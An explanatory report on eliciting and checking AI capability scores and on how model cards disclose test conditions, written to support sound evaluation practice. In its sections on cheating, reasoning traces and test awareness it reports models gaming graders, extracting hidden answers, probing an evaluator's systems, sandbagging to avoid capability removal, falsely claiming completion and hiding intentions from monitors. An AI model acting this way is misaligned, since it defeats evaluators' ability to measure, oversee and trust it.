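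A scaffold tuned to the test is usually the best choice for strong elicitation, because its makers can study failures and add the missing tool, instruction or check. This tuning is legitimate, since an attacker could do similar work on similar tasks. But the makers may fit the scaffold to the particular test items, which an attacker's real target won't resemble.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an automatic system was improving a scaffold for a small Qwen model on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The system produced a program with a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of objects and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. The program never called the model, so its score didn't measure Qwen's ability. A tester can detect this by counting model calls. In subtler cases, the tester can swap in a much weaker model and see whether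 the score falls.

### Tuning on a separate development set

The remedy is to tune the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure the score on another, because even honest tuning inflates the score if both use the same tasks. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good scaffolds on 100 tasks, and each scaffold has a 50% chance of solving any task. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average, by luck. On new tasks, that scaffold would average 50%.

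In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, try them on five development games and revise them twice. The finished scaffolds ranged from useless to nearly perfect, and the gains were larger on the development games than on held-out games. Some revisions saved money but reduced performance.

Tuning can still produce real gains. *Composing Task-specific Agent Harnesses at Test Time with Reusable Primitives* (2026) describes a system that assembled a scaffold for each task from ready-made parts. The system beat Codex on held-out portions of two software tests, and choosing the parts cost less than 5% as much as one attempt.

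A tester can use the following procedure:

1. Split the tasks before anyone starts work on the scaffold. Put closely related tasks, such as those from the same software project, on the same side of the split.
2. Run a simple scaffold on the development tasks as a baseline. Fix obvious failures, such as broken links or unreadable tool calls, before adding anything elaborate.
3. Tune on the development tasks only. Keep a count of the versions tried.
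4. Freeze the scaffold, including its prompts and version number, and run it and the baseline on the held-out tasks with the same budget.
5. Report both held-out scores. If anyone changes the scaffold after seeing them, those tasks become development tasks, and the final score needs new ones.

The fourth step requires an equal budget because a tuned scaffold often makes more attempts or works for longer, so a tester could credit the scaffold with an improvement that extra computation would have produced anyway. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) controls for this by comparing a scaffold that changes as it goes along with a fixed one that can also refine its work.

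Held-out tasks from the same test share its format and subject, so they can't show whether a scaffold works elsewhere. Nadgir and colleagues therefore built a second set of 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, which the original benchmark didn't cover. GPT-5.4 at medium effort in Codex scored 89.5% on these tasks and 94.9% on the repaired benchmark. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the score rules out a collapse like Opus 4.6's in the Duke test.

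Small tests are harder to split because neither half would be very informative. With only 12 problems, for example, the tester can instead tune the scaffold on similar problems from another source and keep all 12 for the final run. If no similar problems exist, using an untuned scaffold avoids a score inflated by tuning on the test problems, but it leaves a larger elicitation gap, which a rule-out claim has to allow for.

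## Checking whether a score is too low or too high

A tester can choose sensible settings and still get a misleading score. A tool may crash on a fifth of the tasks, or the model may find the file that holds the answers, and neither problem is visible in the average score. The tester has to read the transcripts to find them, since these record what the model wrote, which tools it called and what the tools returned.

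METR wrote down an early procedure for this in March 2024. The evaluator gives the model good tools and a good scaffold, studies the remaining failures, fixes the easy ones, and reports the rest. METR hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

In July 2025, AISI described a checklist it had introduced across its teams for elicitation experiments. Researchers start with a baseline and a pilot study, guard against data leakage, and look for "egregious failures" to fix. They also check that the model uses its tools properly and work through prompting techniques that might help. They report negative results so colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Neither METR nor AISI offers experimental evidence that these steps make scores more accurate, but later cases show how wrong a score can be without them.

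### Reading a sample of transcripts

A tester can estimate how common a fault is by reading a random sample of transcripts. If the fault affects a share q of transcripts, the chance that a sample of n contains no example of it is (1 − q)^n, which is about 5% when n is 3/q. A tester therefore has to read about 60 transcripts to be 95% sure of seeing a fault that affects one in twenty.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 4.8% of the transcripts from one hacking test contained a success that came from cheating. At that rate, someone who read only 20 of those transcripts would have about a 37% chance of seeing no examples.

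A targeted sample of runs reveals faults faster, but it can't show how common they are. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, and runs from tasks on which repeated attempts gave very different scores. It also recommends reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, because the model may have found a shortcut.

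Testers who have thousands of transcripts need software for the first pass. Dubois and colleagues describe a model that scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found some refusals but missed others, because models decline in many ways. They then had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal.

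On 400 transcripts, this scanner chose the right category 99% of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but gives the result for Claude Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model achieved it. The check also exposed a gap in the categories, since some models gave up and claimed that the task was unsolvable or the environment faulty. A tester who uses a scanner should therefore read some of the transcripts it passed as well as those it flagged. A scanner that is accurate on refusals may also be less accurate at finding cheating, which is often harder to recognise.

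### Separating spurious failures from real ones

METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and a small fix would remove it on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may cut off part of the instructions, or the scorer may reject a correct answer. The model may also refuse, write its answer in the wrong format, or submit unchecked work with most of its budget left.

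A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or loses track of its goal. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a change that helps on some tasks hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

AISI found many spurious failures in 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting 71 hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they claimed in effect that the task was impossible with the information provided. Two agents called a tool on fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call on every turn. The models came out between February 2024 and May 2025, so newer ones may fail in different ways.

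In doubtful cases, METR suggests that a failure is probably spurious if an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and if the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how many tokens a plan will need might improve with one line of advice in the prompt. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, METR treats the problem as real.

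Which failures count as real also changes as scaffolds improve. In 2024, METR's examples of real failures included difficulty compressing the record of a long task to fit the model's context. Compaction now solves much of this problem for some models. Calling a failure "real" therefore means the tester knew of no good fix at the time, and a later tester may find one.

### Fixing, rerunning and reporting

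The tester makes most repairs on development tasks, for the same reason that scaffold-builders tune on them. In METR's procedure, the tester continues until they have removed the spurious failures and dealt with every major type of real failure or tradeoff. If new types keep appearing, the tester can stop after dealing with the five biggest causes of failure.

The final run uses the test tasks, and real failures on them stay in the score. But METR lets evaluators correct spurious failures, because the fix shouldn't depend on the particular task. They can repair the fault and rerun the task, repair it and continue from the same point, or count the run as a success.

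Counting a spurious failure as a success changes what the score means. Suppose 100 test runs produce 40 successes and 60 failures, and faults in the test caused 15 of the failures. If the tester repairs the faults and 9 of those 15 runs then succeed, the score is 49%. Counting all 15 as successes gives 55%, including six runs that still failed after the repair. The 55% is a cautious figure for claiming that the model lacks a capability, but of the two, only the 49% can serve as a lower bound on capability.

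The tester should decide which failures are spurious before rerunning any tasks. Rerunning every failed task would give the model a second attempt at each one, and some of the new successes would be luck.

METR lists several warning signs to look for before publishing. If repeated runs of one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing. Failure on many easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. Occasional success on very hard tasks may mean a lucky guess can score well. The tester can also run the whole procedure on an older, well-understood model and check whether the result is plausible.

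METR asks evaluators to explain every test run that fell short of full marks and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to improve them. The first team's elicitation gap is at least as large as any improvement the second team achieves on the same tasks.

### Refusals and helpful-only versions

Refusals and policy filters can lower a score a lot. In AISI's study, one agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the developer's policy filter in 30%. If a filter stops 30% of attempts at random, a model that would otherwise solve 60% of tasks scores 42%.

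Rewording the prompt avoids some refusals. For dangerous subjects, testing a helpful-only version of the model works better, because the developer has trained it to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Some developers instead provide a version that only refuses less often. OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals on hacking tasks, along with one that represented the launch model. In another outside test of GPT-5.5, the testers switched to the reduced-refusal version when they encountered refusals.

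If a version without refusals has had different training, it may be worse than the original at following instructions or using tools, so removing safeguards could lower the score. The tester can check for this by running both versions on harmless tasks that need the same skills. METR advises evaluators in its guidelines to use whichever version performs best. The report should still give the number of refusals for each version.

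### Reasoning traces as evidence about a score

Reasoning traces can help testers find out why a model got its score. A trace may show that the model recognised a question from a published paper or found the answer online. It may also show the model deciding to avoid a task without openly refusing it, or working out how the scorer awards points.

Testers can't always see the traces, however. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because AISI didn't have full access to their traces. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets its own amount of reasoning before each action, rarely wrote any for the actions that AISI classed as cheating. When a developer supplies only a summary of the reasoning, it may leave out the evidence testers need.

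A complete trace can also be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. For instance, a model might recall an answer from its training data and then write a derivation of it. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their traces. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

If a model openly describes a shortcut in its reasoning trace, that is strong evidence of a problem. A trace with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that the score is sound, so the tester also has to check what the model did, including the files it opened and the commands it ran.

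Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models didn't reliably admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, found that GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

Traces stay useful only if developers don't teach models to hide things in them. METR welcomes OpenAI's practice of not training models against what they write in their traces, since such training would push models to hide their intentions.

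### Test awareness and deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual, and in a capability test the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes did this to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal.

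Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 by giving it a reason to do badly. According to OpenAI, the model understood that high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. On the main task, it had an incentive to score below 50% but answered 99.6% of questions correctly. It answered every question correctly in two other sets.

The answers therefore showed no deliberate underperformance, but the traces made this result harder to interpret. On the main task, 52% of samples in the sandbagging condition contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning how it behaves rather than what it can do. In some samples, the model explicitly called it a sandbagging test. The share with such signs was 0% in the counterfactual samples, which lacked the incentive, so the incentive probably made the model suspect a test.

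GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it knew that Apollo was watching for sandbagging. But the result doesn't depend entirely on the samples where it showed suspicion. If both percentages cover the same samples, the model got at most 0.4% of all answers wrong. Even if all those errors fell among the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, its accuracy there would be about 99.2%. The model may still have recognised the test in those samples without writing that down.

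Counting remarks in traces can't rule out that possibility. Apollo similarly said of GPT-5.6 Sol, in a statement quoted by the trade outlet Forkast, that fewer remarks about being tested could mean either that a model is less aware of the test or that evaluators can see less of its awareness. Forkast goes beyond that statement in concluding that Sol has learned to hide its awareness.

A tester can remove obvious clues that the model is being tested, such as a folder named "benchmark" that appears in error messages. METR's 2024 guidelines also suggest trying the whole elicitation procedure on a password-locked model, one trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure recovers the model's full score without the password, it can uncover at least that kind of hidden ability. A model that sandbags on its own initiative might be harder to elicit, so the procedure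 could still fail on such a model.

### Correcting for cheating

Cheating affects some scores much more than others. Hamin and Edelman divide it into solution contamination, where the model obtains the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits the scoring. On Cybench and the coding test SWE-bench Verified, each kind they found produced successes in only 0.1% to 0.3% of transcripts. The 4.8% figure came from a test that required models to exploit particular software flaws. Some models crashed the server by flooding it with requests, and the scorer counted the crash as a success. These figures are minimums because the search may have missed some cases.

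Every model AISI checked for cheating on its hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. These attempts don't always succeed, and AISI reads transcripts before publishing results to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. Broken tasks can also provoke cheating. When AISI accidentally made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

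Discounting reward hacking can lower a score substantially. OpenAI reports that it cut METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate.

The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

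| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If h runs succeed without cheating, c succeed by cheating and f fail, the success rate is h / (h + c + f) when the tester counts cheating as failure and (h + c) / (h + c + f) when the tester counts it as success. Leaving out the c runs gives h / (h + f), which is never lower than the first rate or higher than the second. With h = 50, c = 20 and f = 30, the three rates are 50%, 70% and 62.5%.

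As with leaked answers, counting these runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have succeeded without cheating. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly on hard tasks. For Sol, excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon, which is why the interval is so wide.

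METR's usual method is the best of the three for a lower bound, as long as reviewers have caught the cheating. However, METR didn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own results, which an independent test should ideally help to check.

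The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the affected tasks again. Testers should also state the rules clearly in the prompt, because METR thinks the wording can affect how often models cheat. To compare models, testers should run them all on the repaired tasks under the same rules.

Developers can also game a test by correcting its scores. They may want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, so METR's 2024 guidelines treat a much lower score after removing or repeating runs as evidence of gaming. But a large downward correction can be legitimate, as GPT-5.4's result shows. The guidelines allow evaluators to change a task after a suspicious success only if the task has a clear bug or a new human baseline shows that it has become much easier. Publishing the scores before and after a correction, with the reason for disqualifying each success, lets readers judge whether the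 correction was justified.

### Symptoms, checks and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output contains "command not found" or "permission denied" | Missing software or an overly strict sandbox | Search all tool output for standard error messages | Repair the environment and rerun the affected tasks |
| The scorer rejects answers that look right | Wrong answer format or a faulty scorer | Compare a sample of rejected answers with the correct ones by hand | Fix the prompt or scorer, then rescore or rerun every model |
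| The model stops with most of its budget left | It has given up, or expects a person to continue | Compare tokens used with the limit and read the last messages | Tell the model how much budget remains and that nobody will reply |
| The model declines, or drifts to a different task | A refusal or an active filter | Classify refusals with a scanner and check a sample by hand | Rerun with a helpful-only version and report the number of refusals |
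| The model fails many easy tasks | Under-elicitation | Plot success against difficulty and test an older model the same way | Improve the prompt, tools or scaffold on development tasks |
| Scores on one task vary widely between runs | Ambiguous instructions, crashes or lucky guesses | Read the best and worst runs in full | Clarify or repair the task and rerun it |
| The model solves a hard task in very few steps | A shortcut, or a leaked or memorised answer | Check which files and pages it opened before answering | Close the loophole, rerun, and report both scores |
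| The development score is far above the test score | A set-up that fits the development tasks too closely | Try a less tuned set-up on the test tasks | Tune again on more varied tasks and use new test tasks |
| Traces mention a test, or scores fall when success has a cost for the model | Test awareness or sandbagging | Compare runs with and without the incentive | Remove the clues, rerun, and don't base a rule-out claim on the lower score |
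| The same technical mistake survives every fix | A real failure, as far as the tester can tell | Confirm that the tester tried to fix it on development tasks | Leave it in the score and describe it |

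## What model cards report about test conditions

A tester who doubts a score can read the transcripts and rerun the task, but someone outside the company usually has only the model card and can check the score only as well as the reported test conditions allow. People who have read model cards closely, mostly ones from 2025, agree that the leading developers usually mention some elicitation but rarely give enough detail for a reader to judge whether it was adequate.

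### Three cards from spring 2025

The most careful of these studies, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), covers only three cards, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compares each card with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, which all three researchers had helped to write. STREAM came out after the cards, so the developers could not have written them to meet it.

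They also chose companies that already published a lot. Some other companies had released no card for their best model, or had published cards with too little about these tests to compare. The three cards therefore probably make the industry look more open than it was.

For each test in a card, an analyst judged each criterion and noted the supporting passages. A criterion counted as partly satisfied if the card contained every minimum element listed in the standard, and as satisfied if it also contained all or most of the further elements. Two of the authors rated most tests independently. All three then discussed the disagreements and settled the few that remained by majority vote. They sent each company's safety team a summary and invited objections. For the Gemini card, they had time for only one analyst to make the first rating, but all three discussed it afterwards.

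The ratings varied a lot, even within one card. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, the test of laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology test but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human score without the intervals.

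Three of the criteria concern elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and a sufficiently detailed description of the elicitation techniques. None of the three cards gave full details of the techniques. Developers at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in at least one card, but the criterion on techniques seems to be among the seven that no card met even partly. Reed and colleagues published their rating of each test, with reasons, in a spreadsheet that accompanies the paper.

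A card rated "not satisfied" may still include some basic information about elicitation. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many cards do, and that reasonable people could disagree with their ratings. The standard sets a minimum because a reader who learns only that a model had "tools" and "extended thinking" can't tell whether its score is close to the best the model could do.

The cards also lacked example questions, which matter most when a test is private. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons for Claude Opus 4. A reader can't tell from its description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a sequence of steps, so it's hard to know what more reasoning or a search tool would have added. A score near 50% on 33 questions also has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points.

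### An answer format that may have hidden an improvement

A test condition can mislead readers even when the developer states it, as in the o3 card. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so readers would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at practical virology.

OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

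Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio may also have run the models under different settings. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not flagging the difference, since SecureBio published its recommended method after the card came out. When OpenAI changed the format of ProtocolQA, it explained the change clearly.

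The format also affects comparisons with people. The expert virologists' average of 22% comes from the harder format, so the fair comparison is with o3's score of 44%. Using its 59% would exaggerate the model's lead. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the human virology score came from the harder format and Gemini's from the easier one. They disclose the mismatch in a caption, but one of their six comparisons between Gemini and experts is still not like for like.

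### Eight developers compared

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, made a broader but shallower comparison in late 2025. It took one model from each of eight developers and checked whether the developer had published any description of elicitation, using the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as its standard. It found descriptions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It entered "Not Mentioned" for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

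A companion table from the Future of Life Institute gives more detail on biology and hacking tests. Together, the two tables list these conditions for the three most open developers and xAI. A dash means the Institute recorded nothing specific, though the developer may have stated the condition somewhere.

| Model | Tests | Reasoning | Tools | Scaffold | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hacking | — | Terminal, code editor, standard hacking tools | Resets and automatic summaries on one test | Flexible token limits |
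| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Biology | Extended thinking | Yes, not itemised | Agent harness | Five attempts on long-form virology |
| GPT-5 | Hacking | — | Linux machine | Tool harness | 12 attempts |
| GPT-5 | Biology | "Maximum verbosity" | — | — | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hacking | Chain of thought with reflection | Bash and Python | Agent harness | 10 to 50 attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Biology | — | — | — | — |
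| Grok 4 | Hacking | — | — | AISI's Inspect software with an agent harness | — |
| Grok 4 | Biology | — | — | — | — |

The Institute recorded no internet access settings or ablations for any of these tests. It summarised the tests by subject, so an entry may apply to only some of the tests in its row.

Model cards report test conditions more fully for hacking tests than for biology tests, partly because a model can't attack a network without tools and a scaffold but can take a multiple-choice biology quiz with neither. The missing entries for biology still matter, because search added 12 points or more on some medical exams in earlier tests. A reader of a biology score therefore needs to know whether the model could search.

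The number of attempts is the most useful entry in the table, and it shows why developers' results are hard to compare. If a test counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, a model with a 5% chance on each attempt has a 46% chance of solving the task in 12 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Two equally capable models could therefore get very different scores under OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's settings. Readers can see this problem because both companies stated how many attempts they allowed.

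Google DeepMind also gave good detail on its tests of machine-learning research, where it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. The model got about 32 hours in total either way. Google DeepMind also disclosed that it left out two of these tests because they needed internet access, which it considered a security risk.

OpenAI's card had a different weakness. It listed helpful-only versions, scaffolding and prompting as techniques that OpenAI had applied "where relevant", but didn't specify which tests used which. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed refusals for a particular biology test. If it didn't, the score might be low because the model declined to answer, so a general list of techniques can't support a claim that a single test rules out a capability.

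Meta reported running expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help with weapons attacks, but did not disclose their scope or methods. The Institute found no mention of biology or hacking tests for R1 or Qwen3-Max. In those cases, readers have neither scores nor test conditions.

The Institute's entries need checking against the cards. It marked xAI's elicitation as "Not Mentioned", but in the companion table it credited the same company's card with naming an agent harness. It also credited Google DeepMind with human baselines for its biology and chemistry tests, while Reed and colleagues found that the Gemini card compared the model only with other Gemini models. The Institute and Reed's group may have read different versions of the card, or one of them may have made a mistake. The "five of eight" figure is a reasonable rough count of developers who disclosed little, but it doesn't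 prove that a given card discloses nothing.

Developers also sometimes report test conditions outside the model card. The Institute found the set-up of Google DeepMind's deception tests in a separate research paper, and some details of the company's hacking tests in a technical report. These details are public, but someone who reads only the model card will miss them.

Model cards that omit test conditions often report vague results too. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes companies for under-eliciting their models and sharing too little for outsiders to tell by how much. The post notes that Anthropic gave exact results for one set of hacking challenges, in which Claude Opus 4 solved two of four and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. For three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had "achieved generally higher performance"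 than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three. A full account of the scaffold and budget wouldn't help readers much there, because they don't have the score those settings produced.

### An audit of about 100,000 results

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, took the opposite approach to Reed and colleagues and checked a few facts about a much larger set of results, about 102,000 across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They built software that combines public databases of test results and checks for missing information.

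For every combination of model, benchmark and metric, the software checked whether the record included the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum output length. For agentic tests, in which a model acts through tools over many steps, it also checked for the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations lacking at least one basic field | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
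| Combinations lacking the maximum output length | 95.6% |
| Combinations lacking the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agentic results lacking the evaluation plan and limits | 100% |
| Basic fields filled in by developers, where an outside evaluator had also reported the result | 0.0% |
| The same fields filled in by the outside evaluators | 16.6% |

The last two rows come from 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside evaluator reported results. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gap is worse when developers report on their own models.

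That conclusion is sound for the databases but not for model cards. The software reads records from testing programs, leaderboards and volunteers. If a volunteer copies a score from a card but leaves out the token limit, the record will lack information that the card contains. The 100% figure can't be true of the cards themselves, since the Future of Life Institute found limits on attempts in the published hacking tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

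The difference between 0.0% and 16.6% may also come partly from how results enter the databases. Testing programs usually save their settings automatically, so an outside evaluator's record can arrive with the fields filled in, while a developer's result is more likely to be a number copied from a table. The audit doesn't separate this effect from a real difference in openness.

Some fields are blank because they don't apply. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic tells developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the temperature out of their requests, so a test of that model might have no temperature to report. The reasoning effort would be much more informative, but it isn't one of the fields used to calculate the 96.5%.

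The audit is still useful because many people see scores on leaderboards and never open the card, so the test conditions are nearly always missing for them, regardless of who left them out. The audit also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers seldom have a second score to check against the first.

In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported a result, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance rather than to different test conditions. On a test of 100 tasks, two runs of a model with a 50% chance of passing each task would differ by more than 5 points about 44% of the time. The audit applies the same threshold to every test and doesn't account for this variation.

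On the EvalEval Coalition's public *Evaluation Cards* page, which has updated figures, 78% of 134,652 results lack at least one setting. The drop from the paper's 96.5% may not reflect better reporting, because the collection has more than doubled and the page may count missing settings differently. Outside evaluators also supplied 92% of the results, so the overall figure could improve even if developers' own reporting did not.

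Reading the developers' documents directly avoids the database problem but reveals gaps as well. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in a one-page summary for each of three models from technical reports, model cards, blog posts and code. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they couldn't establish the metric or the prompting method for any of the 13 benchmark scores they listed. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, they couldn't find the metric for 6 of 11 scores. They found much more for OLMo 2, an open model, but often had to look up the benchmark's original paper to learn which metric OLMo 2's developers had used.

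Three models are too few to represent the industry, and these are older and mostly smaller than the models in recent safety debates. But the study shows that the databases aren't the only reason test conditions are missing. The study and the three-card comparison together are better evidence about developers' own reporting than the much larger audit.

### Model cards in 2026

Every model in the Future of Life Institute's comparison is now old. The Free Systems *Model Cards* site lists nine model cards from OpenAI between April 2025 and September 2026, and seven from Anthropic between April and September 2026. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November.

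The cards are also long. Free Systems puts GPT-6 Astra's at 28,000 words. A long card can still omit the test conditions, and any it does include can be hard to find.

Some of Anthropic's reporting in 2026 comes close to what a reader needs. For Claude Mythos Preview's results on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic named the tools, gave a token limit and included an ablation without tools. It also disclosed the tools for its biology tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

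These examples show that a developer can publish such details without much difficulty, but they don't show that Anthropic does so for every dangerous-capability test. A general-knowledge exam is the easy case. In hacking and biology tests, an unreported condition could hide a threat, so a reader has to check those tests separately.

The with-tools scores that DeepSeek and OpenAI published for the same exam are harder to interpret because neither DeepSeek's card nor OpenAI's launch table for Astra describes the tools. Launch posts are partly advertisements, so a reader should check Astra's card for the missing settings before concluding that OpenAI withheld them.

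OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment tests can show. It also reports that Astra's monitorability has decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that monitors have a harder time spotting problems from what the model writes. Monitorability matters for capability scores too, alongside tools and token limits, because if a model's reasoning reveals less, a transcript review that finds no cheating or sandbagging is weaker evidence that the score is sound.

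### How to read a card

Nobody needs to check every score in a card of 28,000 words. The following procedure concentrates on the ones that support an important claim.

1. Find the card's main claims about danger, and sort them into claims that the model has a capability and claims that it lacks one. In its card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI treats all three as High in hacking and in biology, and states that none reaches High in AI self-improvement. The last of these is a rule-out claim, so it's the one for which weak elicitation would matter most.
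2. For each rule-out claim, identify the two or three tests that support it. If the card doesn't connect the claim to any test, that is the first thing to ask about.
3. Look for the conditions of those tests in the section itself, then in the footnotes, the appendix, the change log and any linked technical report. If the test is public, the benchmark's own paper may supply the standard answer format and the human baseline.
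4. Mark every condition as stated for this test, stated only in general, or blank. "We used scaffolding where relevant" is a general statement, and for a single test it's worth little more than a blank.
5. Check that the score and whatever the card compares it with come from the same version, answer format and set of tools.
6. Work out which way each blank could move the score, and whether that could change the claim.

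In step 6, the effect of a blank field depends on the kind of claim. As in the opening section, let E be the set of conditions consistent with what the card states. The developer tested the model under some condition e in E, but the reader doesn't know which. The more fields the developer leaves blank, the larger E is.

A large E often does little to weaken a claim that the model has a capability, because a valid score is a lower bound on that capability whichever of those conditions produced it. The budget is an exception, because if the developer spent an undisclosed $10,000 per task, the score doesn't show what someone with $100 could do. Internet access is another, because the model may have found the answers online.

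When a reader sees a claim that one model beats another, the test conditions for both models are unknown. The difference in scores may then come from the conditions, as it partly did when the ranking of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed with the scaffold.

For a rule-out claim, each test condition that the card doesn't report means the elicitation gap could be larger. The card doesn't support that part of the argument, but the reader shouldn't assume that the developer did nothing, or that it followed good practice. Nor should the reader infer the missing condition from a product's default settings, since the developer may have changed them for the test.

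| Blank in the card | How it could affect the reading | What to ask the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | The score may be too low, and the same level may mean different things for different models | Which level did you use, how many tokens did it take on average, and what did the level below score? |
| Tools | The score may be too low for a user who has them | Which tools could the model call, and do the logs show that they worked? |
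| Internet access | The score may be too low without it, or too high if answers leaked | Could the model reach live websites, stored pages or neither, and how many leaks did you find? |
| Scaffold | The score may be too low, and rankings may not hold elsewhere | Which scaffold and version did you use, and what did a simple loop score on the same tasks? |
| Budget and attempts | A tight cap may hide ability, and a large budget may exceed what the relevant user could afford | What were the limits per task, and was the score still rising when you stopped? |
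| Active safeguards | Refusals or filters may have lowered the score | Which version did you test, and how many attempts ended in a refusal? |
| Prompts and answer format | The score may not be comparable with human or earlier results | Does your format match the one behind the baseline? |
| Ablations | The reader can't tell how sensitive the score is to the set-up | Which single change made the most difference, and how large was it? |

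The most useful single question about a score is how it changed when the developer raised the budget or improved the scaffold. A steep rise shows that elicitation was probably inadequate, though a flat result doesn't prove that it was adequate. The answer also shows whether the developer tried more than one set-up.

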